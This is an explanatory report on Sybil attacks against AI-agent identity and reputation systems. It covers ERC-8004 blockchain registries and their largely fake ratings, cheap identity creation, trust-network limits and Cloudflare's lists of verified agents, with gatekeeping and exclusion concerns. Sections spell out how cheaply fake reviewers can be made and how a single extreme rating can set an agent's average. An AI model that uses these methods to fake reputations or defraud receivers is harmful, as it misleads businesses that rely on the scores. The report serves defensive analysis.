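*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a game to study what happens when people can change their names freely. In every round, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each, and two cheaters earn nothing. If a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

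If players can't change their names, they do better by being honest, because others can punish a known cheat in the next round. If they can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 points and return as a newcomer. Established players can respond by treating every newcomer badly until it has built up a record, so that anyone who abandons a name has to go through that treatment again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They prove that if a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing harm, no stable set of strategies in a large population achieves substantially more cooperation than paying dues does.

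For the manufacturer, this would mean low payment limits and slow checks for every new supplier, even honest ones, because any of them could be a dishonest supplier that has discarded its old name.

Ford and Strauss (2008) blame such failures on how easily people can discard online identities, rather than on anonymity itself. Friedman and Resnick would fix this with a certificate provider that gives each person one pseudonym per setting, unrelated to their real name. A banned person couldn't return, and honest users could keep their privacy. But the provider has to prevent anyone from getting two pseudonyms in one setting, so it becomes the kind of authority that Douceur argues is necessary.

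### Why agents make the problem harder

An operator can copy an agent in seconds and give each copy its own key, name and writing style. The copies can place small orders, hold conversations and write reviews without help, so running 200 fake customers takes much less of the operator's time than it would by hand.

Running many agents isn't suspicious in itself, however. A wholesaler might run a separate agent for each of its 5,000 customers to keep their data apart. A directory that allowed only one agent per operator would be useless to that wholesaler. But a receiver would be wrong to count the 5,000 agents as separate companies, even though nobody had lied to it.

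### ERC-8004, a set of registries without a gatekeeper

The largest test of open registration so far uses blockchains, which are shared records that many computers keep in agreement without anyone in charge. Anyone can add an entry by paying a fee, and programs called smart contracts check entries against fixed rules. A user acts through a wallet, an account controlled with a private key.

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It has been live on Ethereum since January 29, 2026, and has three parts:

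- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its addresses.
- The reputation registry stores ratings that others give the agent.
- The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who runs the same job again. It was not yet in use on the main networks in May 2026.

A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard would give every agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier." No company can turn an applicant away or delete a competitor's entry, and an operator that changes its hosting firm keeps its record. Everyone can read the same ratings and build services on them. This benefits operators that don't want their business to depend on whoever runs a single registry.

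The disadvantage is that nobody checks who is registering. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to check whether the domain in an entry matched the agent's own card. An entry that names supplier.example therefore proves nothing until the manufacturer has confirmed it there.

An operator can also sell an entry, because each agent's number is a transferable token. The ratings stay with the number, so a dishonest buyer can acquire a good reputation instead of faking one. A separate Ethereum draft, for trust links between names in a blockchain naming service, describes the same problem. Anyone who buys a name inherits the trust others have placed in it, and the draft suggests short expiry periods to limit the damage.

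ERC-8004 has attracted users while still a proposal, which is not unusual. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards made specifically for AI agents had reached final status.

### What the registries contained

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch until May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents.

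| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
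| Median cost of giving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent have no link to a descriptive file, and 446 transactions created almost half of the agents. On BSC, most files are valid, but many are copies. One description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC. The 3, 4 and 15 percent are generous figures for working agents, because they count the services a file declares, whether or not those services work.

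Some bulk registration is legitimate. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent entries and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Olas, another platform, holds 605 entries, each for a separate service. Xiong and colleagues link 9,726 registrations, or 5.6 percent of the total, to such platforms.

The registries have grown since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October, so the shares from May may have changed.

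### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new wallet usually needs currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back through the first payments to the wallet where the money started. If several reviewers' wallets led back to the same one, on one blockchain or across several, they flagged those reviewers as a possible coordinated campaign.

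This evidence is circumstantial. Two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same currency exchange would share a first funder, and Xiong and colleagues don't describe excluding exchanges' wallets. A platform might also fund the wallets of real customers. Both cases would make the flagged shares too high. But the rule misses an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source, and it leaves out funding by smart contracts.

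The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence in some cases. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These ratings were about three-quarters of all ratings on BSC, and 73 percent of them had a score of exactly 70. Independent customers would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewers' wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. But these wallets account for only 800 of the 122,798 ratings on Base, so the 90.6 percent figure depends much more on the funding rule.

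Other findings also suggest that few ratings on Base came from real customers. Of the 28,592 rated agents, 11,800 had no link to a file, so a customer could hardly have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents commonly use on Base. Those payments could have gone to anyone, so some of these reviewers may never have paid the agent they rated.

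The purpose of the flagged ratings is less clear. For agents that also had other ratings, Xiong and colleagues compared each agent's average with and without the flagged ones. The flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. Someone who wanted to promote agents would not lower their scores, so some flagged reviewers may be automated scoring tools, though their ratings still don't count as independent opinions.

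On Ethereum, the problem was worst for the agents that looked most usable. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81 percent had flagged ratings. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by about 16 points. A manufacturer that first filtered out the empty entries would be left with some of the most inflated scores.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that more active agents on Ethereum tended to have better reputations, after some adjustment. This is weak evidence that the scores can be trusted, because an operator can also create activity between its own wallets.

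### How one rating can move an average

An earlier draft of Ethereum's agent registry limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent's permission before a customer could rate it. The live registry has neither rule. It blocks ratings only from the wallets of the agent's owner and authorized managers, so an owner can rate their own agent by opening another wallet.

A rating can be any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The range is wide because the same field can also hold response times or revenue in dollars. But the built-in summary takes a plain average, so a single extreme rating can completely change an agent's score.

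Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to t. The existing ratings add up to nm. After one more rating v, the average is (nm + v) / (n + 1). Setting this equal to t and solving for v gives the rating that the attacker needs:

v* = (n + 1)t − nm

If an agent has nine ratings averaging 60, they total 540. An average of 90 across ten ratings requires a total of 900, so one more rating of 360 is enough. A competitor could also use a single rating to lower an honest supplier's average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

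If the registry capped ratings at 100, one more rating could raise the average from 60 to only (540 + 100) / 10 = 64. The attacker would then need n(t − m) / (100 − t) ratings of 100, rounded up, which is 27 here. At the median cost, they would total about $1.49 on Ethereum and 7 cents on Base.

Few agents have even nine ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated that, with a cap of 100, a single top rating would lift the median agent to an average of 90 on each of the three blockchains. They looked only at ratings that seemed to use a 0-to-100 scale.

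A median resists extreme values better than an average does, but an attacker can still outvote honest reviewers. Ten ratings of 100 would raise the example agent's median to 100, whatever its nine earlier ratings were. On Base, submitting those ten ratings would cost less than 3 cents, plus the cost of setting up the wallets.

So far, these scores seem to influence only small sums. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median amount received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The researchers did not study whether fake ratings had caused anyone to lose money. An attacker would have a much stronger reason to buy fake ratings if a $50,000 payment were at stake.

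### Proposed repairs, and the standard's reply

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

- A common test should separate working agents from reserved numbers.
- Each type of rating should have a fixed unit and range.
- The built-in summary should use a median or a trimmed average and limit the weight of each reviewer.
- Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
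- Influence should cost more when more money depends on the score, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.
- A default filter should group reviewers by funder or verified identity and limit the weight of each group.

Fixed score ranges and medians would stop the rating of 360, but not someone with enough wallets. Some developers already limit scores in their own versions.

Requiring a payment would help only a little, because an operator can pay its own agent from another wallet and keep the money, minus fees. The current proof-of-payment field helps even less, because nobody checks what a reviewer enters. On Base, 92.6 percent of the ratings that included a proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without evidence.

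A filter based on funding would catch today's careless attackers, but others would soon learn to fund each wallet separately. Grouping reviewers by verified identity would be harder to evade, but it would require someone to verify the identities.

Ethereum's draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible. The standard makes ratings public in a common format and leaves users and rating services to choose which reviewers to believe. In the live version, anyone who requests a summary must list the reviewers to include.

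This division of work is reasonable for a receiver that already knows some of the reviewers. The manufacturer could count only ratings from a dozen companies it has dealt with for years. Those companies would be its trust anchors, and the blockchain would just store their ratings.

A receiver without such a list has little help, because the services that the drafters expected to rate reviewers didn't yet exist when Xiong and colleagues looked. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registries, counts only suitably labeled scores between 0 and 100. This filter would exclude the rating of 360 but keep 200 ratings of 100 from one operator.

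### Why the thousandth identity can cost less than the first

Many defenses try to make each identity expensive by requiring something scarce, such as a phone number or a domain. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows why this often costs an attacker less than designers expect. One phone number can verify several accounts, and one domain can hold many agents, so the attacker pays for the resource once and reuses it.

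In the basic model, a resource costs K and supports up to m identities, and each identity costs a further c. If every identity needs its own resource, g identities cost g(K + c). If identities can share resources, they cost K⌈g/m⌉ + gc, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For example, suppose a domain costs $10 and registering an agent costs another cent. The price of 1,000 agents then depends on the number allowed per domain:

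| Agents allowed per domain | Total cost of 1,000 agents | Cost of the first agent | Cost of the thousandth agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,010 | $10.01 | $10.01 |
| 5 | $2,010 | $10.01 | $0.01 |
| No limit | $20 | $10.01 | $0.01 |

Without a limit, an attacker would pay only $20 for 1,000 agents, not the $10,010 a designer would expect from multiplying the first agent's price by 1,000.

Maleki and colleagues applied their model to published prices for phone-verified accounts and found that assuming a separate number for every account overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also studied Tor, a network that hides users' locations by passing traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. Tor raised its limit on relays per internet address in 2023, and they modeled an increase from two to eight. This made it 8 to 72 percent cheaper to gain control of a quarter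 of the computers that help users find hidden websites. The saving depends on how much an address costs compared with a relay. All of these costs were calculated rather than observed in actual attacks.

A low enough limit on sharing removes the discount without raising the price for someone with a single agent, but it would also raise costs for the honest wholesaler with 5,000 agents. A simpler option is for the manufacturer to give all agents under one domain a single vote when it reads ratings. The wholesaler can then run as many agents as it needs, but each additional vote costs an attacker $10 instead of a cent. This is still cheap if the votes could help win a $50,000 payment.

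Extra identities do less harm when influence depends on a resource that an operator can't use for two agents at once. If votes are proportional to deposits, an operator with $1,000 gains nothing by dividing it among 1,000 agents. But this gives rich operators more influence than poor ones, and a large deposit doesn't show that an opinion is honest.

### Trust networks

AgentValve, the design by Zhang, Luo and Kate, limits how much money fake identities can take in total, without trying to detect them. Each agent states how much money it would trust others with, and the system approves a payment only if links of trust connect the payer to the recipient.

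Suppose the manufacturer trusts a distributor up to $20,000, and the distributor trusts a new supplier up to $8,000. The manufacturer can pay the new supplier up to $8,000 through this path, and other paths could add to the amount. A smart contract makes the payment and reserves the same amount of trust on every link in the path. The reserved trust becomes available again if the manufacturer reports good or acceptable service, but is permanently lost if it reports bad service.

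A dollar limit on each trust link limits the total loss. Suppose honest agents have extended two links of $10 each to agents that an attacker controls. Every payment from an honest agent to the attacker's group has to pass through one of these links, so at most $20 can be at risk at any time. The attacker can create 10,000 more agents and claim unlimited trust among them, but the most that honest agents can have at risk is still $20.

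An attacker could also pose as a customer and file false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. To get a link into the honest part of the network, it must first pay honest sellers and rate them positively. If paths are limited to H links, each dollar it pays those sellers can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents.

Zhang, Luo and Kate tested a prototype on artificial data and on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. With up to 10,000 invented identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. Approving a typical payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. The test supports the accounting, but it can't show whether real companies would make good decisions about whom to trust. For example, a thief could gain trust by delivering several small orders honestly, then cheat.

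The design also depends on a set of starting agents that everyone must assume to be honest. They provide the first links of trust, and a new seller can pay one of them for its first link. Somebody still has to choose whom to trust at the beginning, in line with Douceur's argument. The manufacturer should find out who chose the starting agents before relying on the network for large payments.

### What each defense costs and reveals

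| Defense | Cost of another identity | What it reveals about the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | The full fee every time | At most, which account paid | Honest operators with many agents pay as much as attackers |
| Domain name | Almost nothing under a domain the operator already has | Which agents share a domain | One operator can buy many domains |
| Deposit | Another deposit, which an honest operator gets back | Usually nothing about who it is | Someone has to decide when an operator loses its deposit |
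| Legal identity check | Little for another agent of the same company, but a separate identity needs a new company and a new check | The company behind the agent, for instance through its LEI | Related companies can look separate, and strict checks shut out some honest operators |
| Limit per operator | Nothing up to the limit, then the cost of posing as a new operator | Nothing by itself | The registry must already be able to tell operators apart |
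| Trust network | Little to register, but a new identity brings no new trust | Who trusts whom | The starting agents must be honest |

Fees and deposits can deter cheating without revealing who an operator is, but an operator willing to pay can still cheat. Friedman and Resnick find that an entry fee lets established players trust newcomers immediately, but keeps out those who would gain too little to justify paying it. A supplier that sends two invoices a year is one example. A fee high enough to protect a $50,000 payment would exclude many honest small firms.

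A legal identity check is the only defense in the table that gives the manufacturer a named party to hold responsible. It can't fully rule out one operator posing as several, because one person can own several companies. Still, each extra company takes time and paperwork and may leave a record of its directors, whereas a new wallet takes seconds and leaves no such record.

### Which decisions need distinct operators

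Before paying the $50,000 invoice, the manufacturer needs to know that the supplier is responsible for the calling agent, has authorized it to send invoices, and is owed the money. It doesn't need to know whether the agent is unique, because the real supplier may run one invoicing agent or a thousand. One accountable operator is also enough for most orders, deliveries and refunds.

Other decisions depend on how many separate parties there are:

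- The manufacturer averages ratings or counts votes.
- It compares three quotes in the belief that three companies are competing.
- It asks several agents to check the same piece of work.
- It gives every new customer a free sample or a small amount of credit.

In these cases, the manufacturer should count operators rather than agents. It might treat all of one company's agents as a single party and check whether the companies behind three quotes share an owner. For a free sample worth a few dollars, a weaker rule such as one sample per domain may be enough.

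However, separate operators aren't always independent. Competing suppliers can secretly agree on prices. Three checking agents from different companies may all use the same language model and make the same mistake, so the manufacturer should also ask which model each agent uses.

If the manufacturer can't tell operators apart, it can limit the total credit it gives unknown agents. If it gave each one $500 with no total limit, an attacker with 1,000 agents could take $500,000. With a total limit of $5,000, the manufacturer would lose at most $5,000, however many identities the attacker created. But an attacker could use up the whole amount and leave no credit for honest newcomers.

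## Who decides which agents are admitted, and who is left out?

The manufacturer could rely on someone else's list of approved agents instead of capping credit for unknown ones. Many websites already rely on a list kept by the company that filters their traffic.

The best-known list belongs to Cloudflare, which receives requests to its customers' websites first and either blocks them or passes them on. About a fifth of all websites use the service, according to PPC Land (2026), which covers online advertising. If the manufacturer's invoice portal is one of them, Cloudflare could block the real supplier's agent before the manufacturer has checked anything.

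### How an agent gets onto Cloudflare's list

In August 2025, Cloudflare introduced a category for "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for admission: the agent mostly takes its directions from end users rather than one company, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first entries were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, the browsing services Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Cloudflare's own browsing service. Cloudflare has therefore judged its own product as well as other companies' from the start.

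The signing method is Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* explains that the operator publishes a public key at a web address and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A website that has the address can fetch the key and check the signature. The website's owner still needs to know which addresses belong to agents worth admitting, and the list is meant to provide them.

On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into its older category of Verified bots, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots* (2026). Each entry is now labeled either "Direct", which means that a single operator controls the bot, or "Intermediary", which means that many end users can give it tasks.

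To apply, an operator fills in a form about who runs the agent, what it does, how it uses what it reads and how it proves its identity. Since August 2026, according to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, software has checked whether the agent is already listed, whether the name it gives to websites overlaps with another agent's, and whether its proof of identity works. An agent that passes every check can be listed immediately, and a member of staff reviews the rest. Staff used to check every application by hand, but the yearly number of applications has grown about sevenfold since 2023.

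The current version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself honestly, through a signature, a published list of IP addresses or a DNS record. The agent must also obey a site's published rules for crawlers, keep its request rate reasonable, and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes. The MCP Registry, by contrast, checks only names.

Software can check a signature in seconds, but it can't predict how a new agent will behave. A new agent has no record of misconduct, so a fraudster using a new name may pass. The behavior being judged is also limited to how an agent crawls websites. An agent could follow every crawling rule and still send the manufacturer a false invoice for $50,000.

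### What a website does with the label

Cloudflare used to let all Verified bots into its customers' sites by default. It changed this in July 2026 (Lee and Becker, *Your site, your rules*). Unlisted bots are still blocked by default, but a listed bot is now only "allowable", and whether it gets in depends on its purpose. Site owners can set separate rules for search engines, agents acting on a person's behalf and crawlers that collect training data. Cloudflare tells customers that a rule against agents applies to both listed and unlisted ones.

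Lee and Becker also announced that, from September 15, websites new to Cloudflare would by default block agents on pages with advertisements. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts Publishers in Control With Default Block on AI Web Crawlers* (2026) reports that the changes would also apply to some existing customers. A listed agent can therefore be blocked even if it has done nothing wrong.

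Owners can change these settings, but many probably won't. In June 2024, when AI bots could generally enter by default, Cloudflare found that they had visited about 39 percent of the top million sites on its network. Only 2.98 percent of the sites blocked or challenged them, according to PPC Land. Some owners may have welcomed the bots, but others had surely never looked at the setting. If owners still don't look, the default now keeps unlisted agents out.

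### The case against one company's list

In *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, the blogger positiveblue calls Cloudflare's system "vendor approval not an internet protocol" and says an agent's developer must "get on their list or get treated like a trespasser." On the open web, anyone can write a browser and visit any public page without a company's permission.

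Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, makes a more careful version of this argument. Nemethi approves of signed requests but objects to the system Cloudflare built around them, in which Cloudflare takes the applications, writes the policy, checks the signatures and sells the tools that act on the result. Nemethi considers Cloudflare's careful selection both quality control and gatekeeping, since it makes the label valuable to paying customers but puts new and unusual agents at a disadvantage.

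The list appears to work as a condition of access. FMG Suite, a company that hosts websites, advises outside archiving services to register with Cloudflare so that its firewall doesn't block them. These services have a legitimate reason to visit, but they still need approval from Cloudflare, a third company.

*Cloudflare Verified Bot status*, a feature request to the monitoring firm Uptime.com, describes how each of the firm's customers has to write exceptions for its unlisted monitoring service, put them in the right order and maintain them for every website. So an unlisted agent can get in only if each receiving organization does this extra work. A large company might persuade its customers to do it, but a small supplier probably couldn't.

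Lee and Becker describe the loss of trusted status across more than 20 percent of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth." This is a reasonable way to discipline abusive operators, but an honest operator could lose the same status through a mistake by Cloudflare.

Cloudflare has commercial reasons to want this role. Its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) advertises tools for controlling access to a website and charging for it. Montti (2026), in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, notes that Cloudflare both hosts agents and blocks them. Its critics may have interests too. One critic, Nemethi, writes for the Agent Community, which invites agents to join through its own "Department of Machine Verification".

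None of this proves that Cloudflare favors its own products. Lee states that Cloudflare's browsing service didn't qualify as a Verified bot under the 2025 rules, and that Cloudflare always scores the service's traffic as automated. But outsiders can't check how Cloudflare treats competitors in general.

### A list that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's main reply is that nobody has to use its list. *Beyond IP lists* (October 2025) proposed a common list format, which Cloudflare developed with Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. Each list is a plain text file of web addresses where agents' keys can be found. Anyone may publish one, and a website can import several. Cloudflare publishes its own list in this format.

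*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), whose latest draft dates from October 27, 2026, lets each line of a registry point either to a set of keys or to a signature agent card. This card resembles the A2A agent card but suits a receiving organization better because it describes an agent that makes calls. It can give the agent's name, contact address, purpose, expected request rate and the location of its keys.

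Suppose the manufacturer keeps its own list of 300 suppliers' agents. A request arrives with a signature and the address of a card. The manufacturer's server then takes these steps:

1. It checks that the address is on the list.
2. It fetches the card from that address and refuses to follow any redirect to another one.
3. It checks that the address written in the card is exactly the same.
4. It fetches the key that the card points to and checks the signature on the request.

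A thief who copies the supplier's card fails at the last step because they don't have the private key, and the look-alike domain from earlier fails at the first step. The draft explicitly allows the manufacturer to run such a list without anyone's approval, and a supplier to send in its card directly. For known suppliers, such a list is probably the most useful idea in the proposal, since the manufacturer already has their domains in its contracts.

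The descriptions on a signature agent card, like those on an A2A card, are the operator's own claims, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn receivers not to treat them as verified behavior. A list's reliability therefore depends on its keeper's reasons for including each entry. The keeper can note those reasons in a comment next to the entry, but the draft doesn't require it.

The draft is also unfinished, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Two of its three authors work at Cloudflare and the third at Amazon. Web Bot Auth doesn't yet permit the marker that indicates a receiver should expect a card rather than a set of keys. The privacy section is only partly written, and the section on existing implementations is blank.

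Cloudflare seems to be the only organization with a widely used list of approved agents in this format. Amazon planned to give each AgentCore customer its own key so that receivers could tell the customers apart. This would add many entries for others to sort, but it wouldn't by itself create a second organization that decides which agents to admit.

### The card networks' lists

Payment card companies keep another kind of list. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth, as Cloudflare (2025) announced with the two companies and American Express. An agent's provider is meant to register with the card company, and a shop is meant to check the agent's signature before accepting an order.

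The manufacturer could use this if it sold spare parts online and an unknown agent wanted to buy some. It wouldn't help with the $50,000 request, where the agent asks to receive money, probably by bank transfer.

Unlike Cloudflare, a card company has contracts with banks, which have contracts with shops. Its rules already determine who bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a purchase, and for online orders this is often the shop. Cloudflare's policy page offers a website no compensation if a Verified agent cheats it. Before treating a card company's approval of an agent as protection, a shop should ask its bank whether that approval changes who bears the loss when an order is disputed.

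The matter isn't settled in practice. In November 2026, Cloudflare was still arguing that websites bear the cost of disputed purchases by agents (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare sells a remedy, so it has reason to stress the problem.

Use also appears to be at an early stage. Roberts (2026), in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping*, reported in August that Visa and Mastercard were still adapting their payment systems. Cloudflare's strategy chief expected developers and AI companies to buy first and ordinary consumers to follow.

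### Who is left out

Small firms used to face the clearest barrier. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, because Cloudflare couldn't find smaller bots in the traffic it sampled. A supplier whose agent sent 200 invoices a month, with five requests for each, would have made only 1,000 requests a month. The current policy page has no such minimum, so Nemethi's complaint about volume thresholds seems out of date.

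An individual who uses a large company's agent doesn't have to apply, because the platform's signature covers its users. The signature shows which platform sent the request. Browserbase presents this as a way to vouch for the good intentions of its customers' agents, but a platform can hardly know what every customer intends. The user also depends on both the platform and Cloudflare, since either can end the access.

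Sharing one signature also means that if one user of an agent tests stolen passwords on a website, the website may block everyone who uses that agent. Rijo reports that Cloudflare now offers websites a scrambled identifier for each account, so they can block only the abuser. This should protect other users, provided the platform supplies the identifier honestly and doesn't let banned users open new accounts.

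Open-source agents that people run at home fit the system badly. Each copy gives websites the same name unless its owner changes it, so a second applicant would trigger the duplicate check. The project could register one key for everybody, but then anyone who downloaded the software would have the private key, and the signature wouldn't identify anyone. If each user has a separate key, each has to apply or find someone to vouch for them.

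Cloudflare's first group included Goose, an open-source agent designed to run locally, so open-source software isn't barred as such. But Goose is backed by Block, a large payments company. Cloudflare's November paper on agents focuses on those that run on remote computers and discusses local ones, such as OpenClaw, separately.

Operators without a domain have trouble with all three forms of identification. A signature normally needs a web address for the public key. The other two need fixed internet addresses or control over the DNS records for those addresses, and home users seldom have either. There are two partial remedies:

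- Cloudflare's identity tool, cloudflare.pay, gives any user a permanent web address that several agents can share. Roberts reports that users may remain pseudonymous. However, the address comes from the same company that runs the list.
- The October draft lets a list contain a whole card in place of a web address, and the card can include the public key. The operator then needs no website. But the list's keeper has nothing to check the card against except what it already knows about the operator.

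An operator's country can also affect whether its agents are admitted. Cloudflare is an American company, so US sanctions may prevent it from serving some operators, however well their agents behave. Where internet addresses are scarce, providers often put many customers behind one. Cloudflare's policy forbids listing shared addresses, so operators who have only a shared address must use signatures instead. Signing requires a domain or a platform, and often a payment method that a foreign seller accepts.

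Some people also have good reasons not to identify themselves, such as a journalist whose agent reads a government's website. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not work for those who can't "afford to be identifiable." PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* reports Cloudflare's position that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own browser and reach the web. Cloudflare contradicts that position if it blocks a home-built agent for being unlisted.

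Cloudflare's proposed answer is PACT, which it announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. According to Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*, PACT would let websites vouch for an agent's user without revealing who the user is. This might be enough for reading public pages, but not for the $50,000 request, because the manufacturer needs a named company to hold responsible.

### Fees, reasons and appeals

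A gatekeeper does less damage if it publishes its rules and corrects its mistakes. The table compares Cloudflare's policy page with the October draft's requirements for list publishers.

| | Cloudflare's Verified bots | Lists in the open format |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The policy page mentions none, and a free account is enough to apply | The keeper decides |
| Criteria | Two general requirements, with examples of breaches | The keeper decides and need not publish any |
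| Reason for rejection | Cloudflare's own pages disagree | No duty to give one |
| Notice before removal | The policy page promises none | None for the operator, though receivers can subscribe to changes |
| Appeal | The policy page describes none. An operator can contact support or apply again | None |

Laxman writes that operators whose applications are rejected will see the reason and the steps to fix it. One version of Cloudflare's policy page says the same, but another says the dashboard doesn't show the reason and refers operators to customer support. Either way, the process is better than it was before August 2026, when operators had to email support to find out whether anyone had looked at their application and described the process to Cloudflare as a black box.

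Removal is the more serious gap. One listed breach is having unpatched vulnerabilities, which almost all software has, so this rule gives Cloudflare wide discretion. Another is that an attacker has taken over the service's internet addresses. Fast removal makes sense in that case, since a warning period would help the attacker. But the operator is also a victim, and needs to know immediately what happened and how to be readmitted.

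The open format has the same gap. An optional feature alerts receivers when an entry disappears from a list, but the draft has no such alert for the entry's operator. Adding one would be easy because the card already has a field for contact details.

Visa and Mastercard set the terms for their own lists. An agent provider should get the fees, grounds for removal and appeal procedure in writing before it builds a business that depends on either list.

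### Whether competing lists would help

Several lists would give a rejected operator somewhere else to go, but they would also give a fraudster more chances. Suppose that each of five lists rejects 10 percent of honest applicants and admits 1 percent of dishonest ones, and that their mistakes are independent. These rates are invented. If the manufacturer accepts an agent that is on any of the five, the following changes:

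- The share of honest operators it shuts out falls from 10 percent to 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.
- The share of dishonest operators it lets in rises from 1 percent to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent.

That is an excellent trade for a page of opening hours but a bad one for payments. For payments, a careful receiver would choose one or two strict lists, and honest operators would again depend on those lists.

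The estimated gain for honest operators is also too high, because mistakes on different lists won't be independent. An operator may be left off all five lists because it has no domain. A keeper that copies Cloudflare's list to save work will copy its omissions too.

Websites may stay with the default list even if good alternatives appear. Agent operators will apply first to the most widely used list, and websites will prefer the list with the most agents. Cloudflare's customers already have a list, and choosing another takes effort.

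Cloudflare's demonstration imports extra lists into a web server that the receiver runs itself. If the website is also behind Cloudflare, Cloudflare filters requests first, so the receiver's server can't readmit an agent that Cloudflare has blocked. In October 2025, Cloudflare said it was working on building such lists into its own filters. Until customers can import an outside list there as easily as they can keep the default, the open format gives operators only a limited way around Cloudflare's decision.

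Cloudflare's labels are binding only on its own network. An operator that Cloudflare rejects can still reach the four-fifths of websites that don't use Cloudflare, unless those sites have their own filters. But a supplier can't choose which filter its customers use, so this doesn't help much if its largest customer is behind Cloudflare.

### What would show that gatekeeping does harm

The evidence so far shows that Cloudflare can exclude agents and that some operators have found the process frustrating, but not how many honest operators have lost access. Laxman reports the growth in applications and says the directory has hundreds of bots, but gives no acceptance rate. PPC Land points out that Cloudflare hasn't published how long a decision takes.

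The most useful evidence would be figures on applications, rejections, removals and successful complaints, broken down by the operator's size and country. A high rejection rate among operators that later turned out to be honest would be much stronger evidence of unfair exclusion than a high overall rate, since many applicants may be abusive. The evidence would be stronger still if most of those honest operators were small.

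A test for favoritism would need matched applications, half from agents running on Cloudflare's platform and half from agents on a competitor's. To detect a difference between rejection rates of 10 and 20 percent with reasonable reliability, a researcher would need about 200 applications in each group. That is roughly the size of the whole directory, so an outside experiment is hardly practical. An independent auditor with access to Cloudflare's records could make the comparison instead.

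Researchers could also measure what happens when an agent loses its status but behaves as before. If its requests suddenly fail on thousands of websites whose owners never chose to block it, the list's operators are deciding for those owners, though the list is closer to advice if most owners let the agent back in within days.

The manufacturer can gather some evidence itself by looking for its suppliers' agents among the requests its filter blocked last month. If it finds any, it should add exceptions for those agents and keep its own checks on every invoice they send.

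## What does the history of domain names teach?

Cloudflare's list of agents is little more than a year old, so nobody knows yet how such a list ages. Domain names date from the 1980s, and the organizations that run them have already dealt with squatters, hidden owners, court seizures and expired names. ANS, ARD and DNS-AID inherit these problems because they build on domain names, and other agent directories will probably face similar ones.

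### One root under separately run names

In the early 1980s, computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, found each other through a single file that listed them all. SRI, a research institute in California, maintained the file, and every site had to keep fetching the latest copy. As the network grew, one office could no longer keep up with the changes.

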